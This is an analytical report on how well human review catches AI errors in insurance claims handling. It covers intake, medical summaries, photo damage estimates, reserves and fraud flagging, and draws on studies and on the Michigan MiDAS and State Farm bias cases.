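Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better of people or AI alone. For decisions between fixed options, such as paying or refusing a claim, the shortfall was 0.27.

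The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI did better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. When classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

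Most of those systems were not generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found and read the studies, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

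An insurer that compares handlers using AI with handlers working unaided will therefore probably find that AI helps. That comparison doesn't test whether the handlers improve on the AI, which is what matters when deciding whether to review its output. The pooled results also vary too widely to predict the outcome in any one claims department. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this correlation.

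### Checking court files, facts and medical messages

The experiment closest to claims work concerned debt collection. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can order payment by default, but its staff must first check the creditor's documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students 12 cases each, with about 55 pages in a typical case and a limit of 10 minutes. Some students worked unaided, while others saw an AI recommendation on each legal requirement, with quotations linked to the original pages.

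Students aided by the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. The gains varied by type of problem. In 18 reviews of cases where the creditor had asked for more than its complaint allowed, aided students caught the problem 94% of the time and unaided students 61%. In six reviews where the creditor had not proved it owned the debt, both groups missed the problem half the time. These samples are small, but they show why an average improvement doesn't guarantee better detection of every serious error.

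*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared an AI checker with online workers at checking the facts in 1,918 sentences written by AI. The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual workers on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

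Professional training does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had planted.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who are short on time can miss errors even when no AI is involved. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court in the debt study spend about four minutes on each case and must check more than a dozen requirements in that time. Research assistants who applied detailed guidelines to the same kind of case took 14.1 minutes on average. Worledge and colleagues found that 4% of 188 default judgments granted by the court should have been denied entirely and another 10% were for the wrong amount.

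Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If the AI is wrong on 1% of files, a handler who reviews 40 a day will meet a mistake about once every two and a half days. That handler could approve everything and be right 99% of the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention.

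A recommendation can also anchor reviewers, pulling their own judgement towards it. In the DeepMind experiments, workers who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. A handler who first sees a suggested settlement of $4,000 for a neck injury may think $5,000 is generous, even if similar injuries settle for $8,000.

Sometimes the reviewer never sees the information that would expose the mistake. If an AI summary of a medical report omits an earlier scan, a handler who reads only the summary can't tell that it is missing. Green also cites experiments in which a risk score led judges and law students to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A fraud score could similarly draw a handler's attention to the late reporting of a claim and away from the hospital stay that explains the delay.

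Even a handler who spots an error may have little reason or power to act on it. Accepting a recommendation might take one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's approval. For a handler with a daily quota, each rejection leaves less time for other claims. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it.

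Reviewers can also lose skill as software does more of the work that kept them in practice, which leaves them least prepared when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that it now applies to AI agents. New handlers may never acquire the skill. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* warns that hiring fewer juniors could leave insurers short of experienced people for complex losses. That shortage is a forecast, but Claims Journal (2026) reports that advertisements for entry-level adjusters have already fallen by nearly 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs generally.

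### What claims handlers say about the tools

Research by the job sites Glassdoor and Indeed, reported in Claims Journal, found that 98% of claims adjusters' comments about AI in Glassdoor reviews were critical between June 2025 and May 2026. The figure for all jobs was 53%. One Glassdoor reviewer complained of often spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI mistakes because supervisors did not verify anything.

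Taylor (2026) interviewed claims handlers for the WIRED article *You Know Who Really Hates AI?*. Ahmad Jackson, who worked for a large insurer, described a surge of claims that the AI intake system had sent to the wrong department. Some AI summaries contained invented details, and when Jackson unknowingly repeated them, claimants and their lawyers blamed him. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster who is now a consultant, said that a smudge on a lawyer's document could make the AI invent a detail, leading to an incorrect payout.

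These accounts show how human review can fail. The 98% covers only people who chose to write a review and mention AI, so it is not an error rate, and Claims Journal does not give the number of reviews. Handlers also have other reasons to be angry. Carrier Management lists fear of being replaced and pressure to use the tools alongside complaints about the quality of the work. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports that employees in general are most negative about AI where leaders' ambitions go beyond what the company has put into practice.

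Handlers also see an unrepresentative set of claims. If software pays a windscreen claim correctly, a handler may never open the file, whereas misrouted and confused claims go to handlers. But handlers are well placed to notice faults that a dashboard would not show, so an insurer should log their corrections and the minutes each one takes. The tool is wasting time if correcting its summary takes 15 minutes and writing one from scratch takes 12.

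### Designs that may help

Having the reviewer form a view before seeing the AI's can reduce anchoring. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. For the neck injury, the handler would enter a value based on the medical records, then see the model's figure and explain any large difference. This takes longer, and a stubborn handler may keep a poor first estimate, so it suits injury valuations and proposed denials better than bumper repairs.

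Another option is to show reviewers evidence without the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance for workers on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Only search results with selected quotations reliably improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. The benefit disappeared in a later round, after the workers had gained practice. By then, showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence together made them less accurate than they were unaided.

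The law students did benefit from seeing the AI's verdicts, perhaps because their task was different. The AI was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, and a quotation could often settle the question, whereas the online workers handled cases on which the AI was less accurate than they were. An insurer could therefore show handlers a verdict with its source for simple facts, such as whether the policy was in force, but only the evidence for a disputed injury. The handler must still open the source, because some users treat the mere presence of a citation as a sign of accuracy, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

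A second reader can catch what the first one missed. In a later round with evidence on the low-confidence sentences, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Software can also serve as a second reader. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, but the study did not count false alarms, which would take up a handler's time. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. A second reader who sees the same incomplete file may therefore add little, and one who sees the first reader's answer may just agree with it.

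Workload limits are simpler but probably matter as much. A reviewer can finish 120 files in an eight-hour day at four minutes each, but only 34 at 14 minutes each. An insurer that wants slower checking must hire about three and a half times as many reviewers or send them fewer claims. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and preserving their skills. Handlers could, for example, settle a random share of claims without AI, which would also show how accurate they are unaided.

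### Why an override rate proves little

Insurers can easily count how often reviewers change the AI's recommendation, but this override rate doesn't show whether review works. It includes both changes that correct errors and changes that introduce them, and it leaves out the errors that reviewers miss. In the invented example below, each team reviews 1,000 recommended denials.

| | Careful team, accurate AI | Inattentive team, weaker AI |
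|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials recommended | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong denials corrected | 16 | 20 |
| Correct denials overturned | 10 | 6 |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Wrong denials sent out | 4 | 80 |

Both teams look the same on a dashboard, although one lets through 20 times as many wrongful denials. The Los Angeles court's rejection rate was even less informative. The court rejected none of the 92 requests for default judgment in a sample, even though six had defects serious enough to require rejection.

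A high override rate can mislead too. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. If an insurer responded by requiring handlers to overturn 5% of recommendations, the handlers could comply by picking files at random. If the AI recommended 1,000 denials and 20 were wrong, overturning 50 at random would correct about one wrongful denial and reverse about 49 correct ones.

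An insurer can measure this better by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. The insurer should also include files known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers change a right decision to a wrong one. The planted errors need to resemble real ones and include missing documents as well as wrong figures. Staff must remove the test files before any letter or payment goes out.

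Appeals offer another check, though none of the experiments above tested them as feedback for reviewers. When an insurer reverses a denial, it should tell the original reviewer whether the file already contained the deciding evidence, because the reviewer may have done nothing wrong if the claimant supplied a new medical report on appeal. Like complaints, appeals come only from people who object, and in the Los Angeles debt cases only 6% of defendants responded.

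### Review that does not improve accuracy

Supporters of human review can argue that it has purposes besides accuracy. A reviewer can be accountable for the decision, listen to the claimant and make exceptions. The experiments mostly compare answers with a known standard, so they would not measure these benefits, which all depend on what the reviewer can do.

Accountability is valuable if a named person can explain the decision and change it. A handler who signs off 120 denials a day can rarely do either, so the signature mainly provides someone to blame. Green makes this objection, and Jackson's experience with the invented details fits it. The manager who set the threshold and the workload should also answer for the results, because that manager can change them.

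The case for having a person talk to the claimant is stronger. Geoffrey Conrad, a claims executive in Alabama, lost his house to a fire before he joined the industry. He told Taylor that he had needed somebody to make sure he and his family were safe, and would have been furious to receive an estimate generated from photographs. But a reviewer who approved that estimate without speaking to him wouldn't have helped him either. Claimants benefit from a conversation, which could take place while software prices the roof. It may also improve the decision, because people mention facts that the forms don't cover.

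Exceptional claims need a person with discretion. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI agents should work together, includes an invented British car claim in which the claimant mentions that the crash happened on the way to their mother's funeral. The AI flags the bereavement, and a rule sends the file to a senior handler within four hours, whatever the claim's value. The example illustrates how software could help find exceptional cases, but because it is invented, it is not evidence that the arrangement works.

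Discretion can also introduce unfairness. Green cites studies in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Insurers should record the reason for each exception and compare which claimants receive them. If handlers waive a late-reporting rule for articulate claimants but not for others in the same position, the insurer should write the exception into the rule so that it applies to all of them.

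## Can intake, triage, damage estimates and reserves run without a person?

Software can do most of the work of intake, triage, damage estimates and reserves without a person. None of these steps formally decides the claim, and the insurer can revise each one later. A reserve error mainly affects the insurer, but an error in one of the other steps can cost a claimant money without her ever learning of it. For example, a handler can make an exception for a bereaved driver only if a person or software recorded the bereavement.

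In *EIOPA Consultation*, the Actuarial Association of Europe objected that a draft passage on image processing could suggest that such uses are inherently low-risk, although they can have significant effects in claims handling. It also asked whether controls should depend on the insurer's size or on the harm to customers, since even a small insurer's claims system can seriously affect people's lives.

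### Turning a phone call into a claim record

At intake, speech recognition transcribes the call, and a language model uses the transcript to fill in fields such as the date, the vehicles and any injuries. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) recommends defining the fields first, so that the same words mean the same thing in every claim. The driver with the sore neck might say that her neck hurts, that she thinks she has whiplash, or that a doctor has diagnosed whiplash. If the model records "whiplash" in all three cases, the record won't show whether a doctor diagnosed it.

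*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined AI summaries of 31 calls about heart attack patients. Several times, the summary recorded a drug as given when a doctor had only mentioned considering or preparing it. Two summaries put events in the wrong order, which in a motor claim can decide who was at fault. Reviewers complained more often about missing details.

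A safer design limits what the model may infer. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a system for medical phone triage, the model records a patient's age and sex only if the nurse's note states them, and otherwise leaves the fields empty. It then answers a clinical guideline's questions one at a time, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a recommendation that staff can trace to a specific question. In a car accident claim, an empty injury field should prompt the question "Was anyone hurt?" and never be treated as "no injury".

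The claimant is the person most likely to notice a wrong entry, if she sees the record. The insurer should send it to her in plain language straight after the call and let her correct it without contacting a handler. It should also keep the original recording and both versions of the record, in case anyone later disputes what she first said.

A claimant's correction must carry enough weight. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads each document separately and then combines the results, partly according to the authority of the source. Medical providers' letters have a weight of 0.95, an adjuster's first notes 0.70 and phone transcripts 0.45. Newer documents gain some weight, but an adjuster's note could still outweigh a claimant's phone call correcting it. Those weights may suit an actuary estimating costs,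 but at intake a correction should reopen the question.

### What AI summaries of medical records get wrong

An injury claim also includes medical records, which a language model can summarise for the handler. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The AI invented information at a rate of 1.47% and left information out at a rate of 3.45%. About 44% of the inventions could have affected the patient's diagnosis or care. If 1.47% of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, a 50-sentence summary has about a 52% chance of containing at least one.

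Error rates depend heavily on the model and the task, and studies count errors differently. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reported hallucination rates of 23–25% for small models trained to summarise stroke treatment reports. The most common hallucination put a blood vessel on the wrong side of the body. A similar mistake about a shoulder could make a valid injury claim look inconsistent. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, one AI summary wrongly described a pelvic scan as normal, an error that could lower an injury offer. Others invented follow-up appointments, which could raise it.

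Summaries written by people have faults too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's version above a clinician's in 25 of 70 simulated cases. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries, but they also thought some of the clinicians' summaries lacked detail and one had a significant omission.

*After the Rush to Build* (Lomond, 2026) attributes further losses of information to page layout and repeated summarising. The article was sponsored by SiftMed, which sells software for reading medical records. A form with a circled pain score of 7 and a ticked box for "modified duties" might be summarised as "patient reports ongoing pain", which leaves out the limit on the patient's work. Six months into a claim, a new handler may be reading a summary of a summary. SiftMed's AI chief says insurers building their own tools see 80–85% accuracy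 early on, but no published test supports that figure.

The claimant's doctor or lawyer may spot such errors, but often only after the insurer has made a low offer. To catch them earlier, an insurer can link each statement in the summary to its source page and rebuild the summary from the original records whenever new ones arrive. The handler should still read the originals for the facts that most affect the claim's value, such as the diagnosis, the treatment and any limits on work.

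### A triage label can decide who sees the file

A triage model predicts a claim's cost or complexity, and the insurer's rules use that prediction to assign the claim a queue and a deadline. Some insurers also use a fraud score. Errors are likely near the boundary between two categories. Two pharmacists scored the output of Lieberthal and colleagues' system on 20 synthetic claims. They gave it averages of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5, but differed by two or more points on 38 of 200 scores. About 60% of these disagreements concerned neighbouring severity categories, such as moderate and major.

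The harm from sending a claim to the wrong queue depends on whether a person reviews the claims there. If a serious injury claim goes to a junior handler, the handler can pass it on, and the claimant loses a few days. If it goes to straight-through processing instead, a handler might never open the file.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 claims involve an injury and the model misses 3% of them. It then puts 30 injury claims among 9,000 simple ones. If auditors check 200 files from that queue at random, they have about an even chance of finding none of the 30. A better check is to search every original transcript and message in the queue for words such as "hospital", "pain" and "ambulance". Relying on the extracted fields could miss these claims, because a claim may be in the queue only because its injury was left out of those fields.

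A sign of vulnerability is even easier to miss. A claimant may mention a death in the family, or say that he can't read his letters. If the software misses the remark, he may get the standard letters and deadlines, and lose money because he doesn't reply in time. He can't complain that he wasn't given a senior handler if he never knew it was possible. AAE reported that some of its members wanted vulnerability and financial literacy to affect how strictly insurers control AI.

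The threshold for a vulnerability flag should be low because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a handler's time. The insurer can also ask whether anything would make the claim harder to deal with, since not everyone volunteers this. The flag should include an instruction for the handler, such as "phone instead of writing", without exposing more private detail than necessary. In the invented bereavement example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, the log records when the flag was raised and when the senior handler made a decision, so the insurer can check whether people who need quick help get it.

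### What a photograph can't show

To estimate damage, an image model identifies the damaged parts, and pricing software adds up the cost of parts and labour. Classifying the type of damage is easier than producing an estimate. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on labelled photographs of cars and found that it classified damage about as well as traditional image models.

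Locating the damage is harder. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (Hogale, Pai and Ravi, 2026) tested a small open model that writes damage reports. When the model saw only the photograph, 78% of its reports described damage of a type or in a place that human labels did not support. When it also received an outline and a written summary of the damage, the figure fell to 31%. People had checked the outlines, so a fully automatic system might do worse, though a larger model might do better. The measure counts invented damage, which tends to raise the damage estimate, but not missed damage, which lowers it.

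Even a perfect image model can't detect a cracked bracket hidden behind a bumper. According to Experian's *Are Car Insurance Photo Estimates Accurate?*, insurers and an industry body, the Insurance Information Institute, maintain that photo estimates match a field adjuster's for visible damage. Repair shops complain mainly about damage the photographs don't show, so both sides may be right.

Most of the figures on the size of this gap come from companies with a stake in the answer:

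- Claims Mag's *Visual AI risks missing the damage that matters in motor claims* (2026) reports an analysis by Laird, which sells engineering assessments. Among items that emerged when a shop took the car apart, about 60% were missing from comparable first assessments. The data came from over 250,000 supplementary assessments, so they overrepresent cars whose first estimate fell short.
- Mitchell International, a claims services firm, found that the extra amounts added after photo estimates averaged 67.4% of the original estimate between 2013 and 2017, according to Claims Journal (2019). CollisionWeek's *Mitchell Third Quarter 2018 Industry Trends Report Examines Photo Estimating Trends* (2018) gives this as nearly double the share for physical inspections. The figures predate today's image models.
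- CCC (2025), which sells estimating software, says that its AI writes 82% of the final estimate amount on average, in under 80 seconds. On a $2,400 repair, that would leave $432 for a person to add.
- In Collision Repair Mag's *Reader Survey*, 96% of senior figures in the Canadian repair industry said that insurers' estimates need changes. Repair shops earn more when estimates rise.

These figures don't give an error rate for current AI, but they agree that a first estimate from photographs is often incomplete.

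### When a low estimate becomes the settlement

When a repair shop reports that an estimate was too low, the insurer adds to it through a supplement. This works only if the car goes to a shop. An owner who accepts $1,500 in cash and lives with the dent will never learn about hidden damage such as a broken bracket. Even with a shop involved, the original estimate can be hard to change. A writer in the trade magazine FenderBender described an insurer that would not change a photo estimate until a shop had inspected the car and submitted a supplement. The final cost was 210% of the original estimate. This is only one case, but the insurer's rule would make any owner subject to it do the work of getting an estimate corrected.

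Hidden damage can also change whether the car should be repaired at all. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Rule-Making Order* (2026) defines a car as a total loss if the repair cost plus the salvage value reaches the car's market value. Suppose a car is worth $6,000 and would fetch $1,500 as salvage. A $4,000 repair estimate brings the total to $5,500, so the insurer approves the repair. If the shop then finds another $800 of damage, the total is $6,300, and the insurer has started repairing a car it should have written off. An estimate this close to the limit needs a physical inspection before work begins.

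When a car is a total loss, the settlement depends on the prices of similar cars, which software can also get wrong. Collision Repair Mag reports that Audatex, a valuation supplier, uses vehicle listings without necessarily inspecting each car's condition. An insurer that assumes the advertised cars were in better condition than the claimant's may pay less. In Washington, a claimant whose payment is reduced for this reason can now ask for the photographs and documents behind the comparison.

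### Easy corrections and mandatory handovers

Automation suits claims with visible damage and clear facts, as long as mistakes are easy to correct. The claimant should see the parts, prices and photographs behind an estimate, and be able to mark what is missing or ask for an inspection. Some regulators already require part of this. New Hampshire insurers must offer an in-person inspection on request, even to people who have already sent photographs (Insurance Journal, 2025). Washington's new rule entitles policyholders to an inspection within five days or at another agreed time, and bars insurers from insisting on photographs alone (PropertyCasualty360, 2026).

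Four situations should always send the claim to a person, whatever the model's confidence:

- Injury, because the cost depends on a recovery that has barely begun.
- Vulnerability, because the standard process may itself cause harm.
- Disputed liability, because photographs of a damaged bumper rarely settle who had the green light.
- Unreadable evidence, such as a blurred photograph or a handwritten note, because software may treat what it can't read as absent.

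Manitoba's public insurer, MPI, is even more cautious. Only certain collision claims qualify for photo estimates, and an estimator reviews every submission, according to MPI's *Photo-based estimating*. Reviewing every submission costs more, but it gives customers a person to question from the start.

Keeping the model's task narrow also makes checking easier. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on warranty claims to suggest a repair from the customer's complaint and its cause, and left approval to an adjuster. About 80% of its suggestions nearly matched the repair on record. But a model trained on past decisions can also learn past mistakes, so a match doesn't prove that the repair was correct.

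The remaining automated estimates need sampling, with more checks where an error would cost more. For certain claims, the Code of Massachusetts Regulations requires insurers to have licensed appraisers carry out intensified appraisals of at least 25% of cars with repair estimates under $4,000 and at least 75% of those above. These appraisals are meant to check repairs, but insurers could sample AI estimates in the same way. They should not rank claims by the estimate alone, because a car with badly underestimated damage would be placed in the group that gets fewer checks. A displaced wheel or a hard impact should put a car in the high-severity group even if the estimate is only $1,500.

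### Why reserves need an actuary more than a handler

An insurer can automate reserves with less case-by-case review because it owes the claimant the same amount whatever it has set aside. Reserves that are too low make its profits look higher than they are until it pays the claims, and reserves that are too high tie up money it could use elsewhere. A large enough shortfall could threaten its ability to pay claims, but that depends on its total reserves rather than on any one file.

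Random errors in individual reserves mostly cancel out, while shared errors add up. Suppose a model's reserves have independent errors with a standard deviation of $3,000 per claim. Over 10,000 claims, the total would typically be off by about $300,000 ($3,000 × √10,000), or $30 per claim. If the model also sets every reserve $200 too low, that adds a $2 million shortfall. A handler approving a single reserve cannot detect a $200 bias among errors of $3,000. An actuary can probably detect it by comparing 900 finished claims with their reserves, because the average error across them is uncertain by only about $100 ($3,000 / √900). Simple claims finish first, so the actuary must also compare payments on open claims with what the model predicted for claims of that age.

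Language models could improve these predictions by reading notes that actuaries can't easily use now. Lieberthal and colleagues tested this with the chain ladder method, which projects future payments from how payments on older claims grew. They applied it to 420 synthetic claims, first as one group and then split by severity. The split reduced the error in estimated future payments from 6.5% to 4.0%, or from about $52,000 to $32,000. They did not test whether the gain was statistically significant, and real records are messier. Major claims made up 22% of the claims but 82% of the estimated future payments, so wrongly labelling a major claim as moderate could distort the estimate much more than confusing two minor ones.

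Actuaries should monitor the reserving model's errors separately by claim severity and type, retest it after every update, and have the power to adjust its reserves or stop using it. Claims handlers should still review a reserve when the injury is catastrophic, coverage is in doubt or the figure suddenly jumps, because one such claim can distort total reserves.

Monitoring can miss a bias that affects what claimants are paid. If handlers treat the reserve as a ceiling, settlements will be close to it, and a model that undervalues neck injuries will appear accurate. An insurer can test for this by hiding the reserve from handlers on a random share of injury claims. If those claims settle for $7,500 on average and similar claims with a visible reserve settle for $6,000, seeing the reserve is probably leading handlers to offer less.

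## Who should act on a fraud flag?

A fraud flag can delay a claimant's payment before anyone has examined the claim. Software can search for suspicious claims and rank them, but a trained person should decide whether to investigate a claim, keep the payment on hold or accuse the claimant. Even a fairly accurate model can flag more honest people than fraudsters, and it learns from records of people the insurer already suspected.

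### How fraud models work

Insurers often combine several methods, because each finds a different kind of fraud and makes different mistakes.

| Method | How it works | An honest claim it could flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Staff write fixed conditions, such as a loss within 30 days of buying the policy | A storm hits a week after the owner moves in |
| Supervised score | A model trained on past claims, labelled fraudulent or honest, estimates how much a new claim resembles the fraudulent ones | The claimant reports late because she was in hospital |
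| Anomaly detection | A model picks out claims that differ from the usual pattern, without needing labels | The car is rare and its parts are expensive |
| Network analysis | Software links claims that share phone numbers, addresses, doctors or repair shops | Neighbours all use the only garage in town |
| Image forensics | Software looks for signs that someone edited, reused or generated a photograph or document | The claimant's phone sharpened the picture automatically |

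A supervised model needs examples of known fraud, which an insurer gets only from claims it has investigated. The insurer usually counts all other claims as honest, including undetected fraud. The model therefore learns whom investigators used to suspect as well as what fraud looks like.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two districts, and 20 in each district are fraudulent. Investigators examine 100 random claims from the first district and 300 from the second, and recognise every fraud they see. On average, they find two frauds in the first district and six in the second. The records show three times as much fraud in the second district, although the true rates are the same. A model trained on these records will send investigators more claims from the second district, where they will again find more fraud.

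The fraud labels used to train a model may also be unreliable. An insurer might record fraud when a court convicts someone, when an investigator has strong suspicions, or when a claimant stops replying, which some honest people do out of exhaustion. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reported more than 18,400 suspect claims for 2025. A model trained on suspect claims would learn to predict suspicion rather than fraud.

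One remedy is for investigators to also check a small random sample of unflagged claims and count frauds per claim investigated. In the example, that rate is 2% in both districts. Investigators can do most of these checks by reading the file, so that honest claimants don't have to answer questions just for the statistics.

### Why most flags are wrong

Fraudulent claims are much rarer than honest ones, so a small error rate on honest claims produces many false flags. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. A model that catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones produces 160 true flags (0.8 × 200) and 490 false ones (0.05 × 9,800). Only about a quarter of its 650 flags are correct, and it misses 40 fraudulent claims.

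| Fraud rate | Frauds caught | Honest claims flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 100 | 98 | 51% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

An insurer would need a better model to get the results in the second row. The third row is closer to the result of raising the threshold on the same model, which avoids flagging most of the honest claimants but misses 60 more frauds.

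Investigators reduce the number of false accusations but don't eliminate them. If they correctly judge 90% of the fraudulent claims and 90% of the honest ones among the 650 flagged, they will confirm 144 frauds and wrongly accuse 49 honest claimants. About a quarter of the people they accuse would then be innocent, so even a good investigator's conclusion needs to be reviewed before the insurer refuses a claim for fraud.

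### Michigan's automated fraud findings

A Michigan state agency let software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), make fraud findings about unemployment benefits with no person involved. The agency had been under financial pressure and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). Because MiDAS was a public benefit system, we can't use its record to estimate how often private insurers' models are wrong.

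From October 2013, MiDAS checked claimants' records for discrepancies, such as earnings that an employer had reported differently, and decided fraud cases automatically. It also searched six years of earlier claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Bridge Michigan reports that Michigan later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the findings and that it had imposed large fines automatically. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reports that the accused also faced aggressive debt collection.

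The state has acknowledged that the system accused about 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, according to the AI Incident Database. An initial state review found an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies that rate to more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, whereas InsuranceNewsNet applies it only to findings that no person had reviewed. The state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings by then, which suggests it had checked roughly 22,000 at a 93% error rate.

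Michigan's state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure would be weak evidence without the state's own review. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, which kept them from appealing in time.

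Human review reversed thousands of findings, but only after the state had imposed penalties. Agency staff then moved away from the automated system, and the state reassigned the agency's director. The 93% figure doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer would have caught before any penalty. A reviewer with a few minutes per file and no reply from the claimant might have approved many of the same findings.

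The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused people settled one lawsuit with Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in early 2017. A lawyer for the plaintiffs expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed. In a class action that began in 2015, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs were entitled to compensation. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, according to Michigan Public (2022). The Michigan Attorney General called this "fair compensation" in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

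A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Only about 8,100 people were eligible, because the settlement excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015. It averages less than $2,500 per eligible person before legal fees.

The state seized wages based on its own finding, which a private insurer can't do. But the insurer already holds the claimant's money, so it can do similar harm by not paying.

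### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over its handling of her storm damage claim. Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined the suit in March 2023. Both allege that the insurer uses software to predict fraud and decide which claims need more scrutiny, and that this software puts Black customers through more delay and paperwork. State Farm denies the allegations, according to Bailey in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*.

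Wynn's townhouse and three connected ones lost their roof membrane in the same storm. She says State Farm asked her for more documents and inspections than it asked of her white neighbour, took about three months longer and covered less of the repair. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, sets out these allegations and the results of a survey the plaintiffs rely on. According to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, YouGov surveyed 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states in 2021.

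In the survey, State Farm processed 39% of white policyholders' claims within a month, compared with 30% of Black policyholders' claims. It asked 46% of white policyholders and 64% of Black policyholders for additional material. Both differences were statistically significant. It is unclear whether the survey accounted for other differences between the claims, such as the type of damage. A survey of customers also cannot establish whether software, staff or both caused these differences.

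The plaintiffs also describe the feedback loop from the two-district example. If a model directs more scrutiny at Black claimants, investigators will find more of the fraud among them, and the next model will flag them even more often. This can happen even if the model has no data on race, because other details, such as an address, may be correlated with race.

In September 2023 the court dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims and allowed one to proceed under the Fair Housing Act, which bans racial discrimination in services connected with housing. The plaintiffs argue disparate impact, meaning that a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. At that stage the judge had to accept their factual allegations as true, and so did not decide whether State Farm had discriminated.

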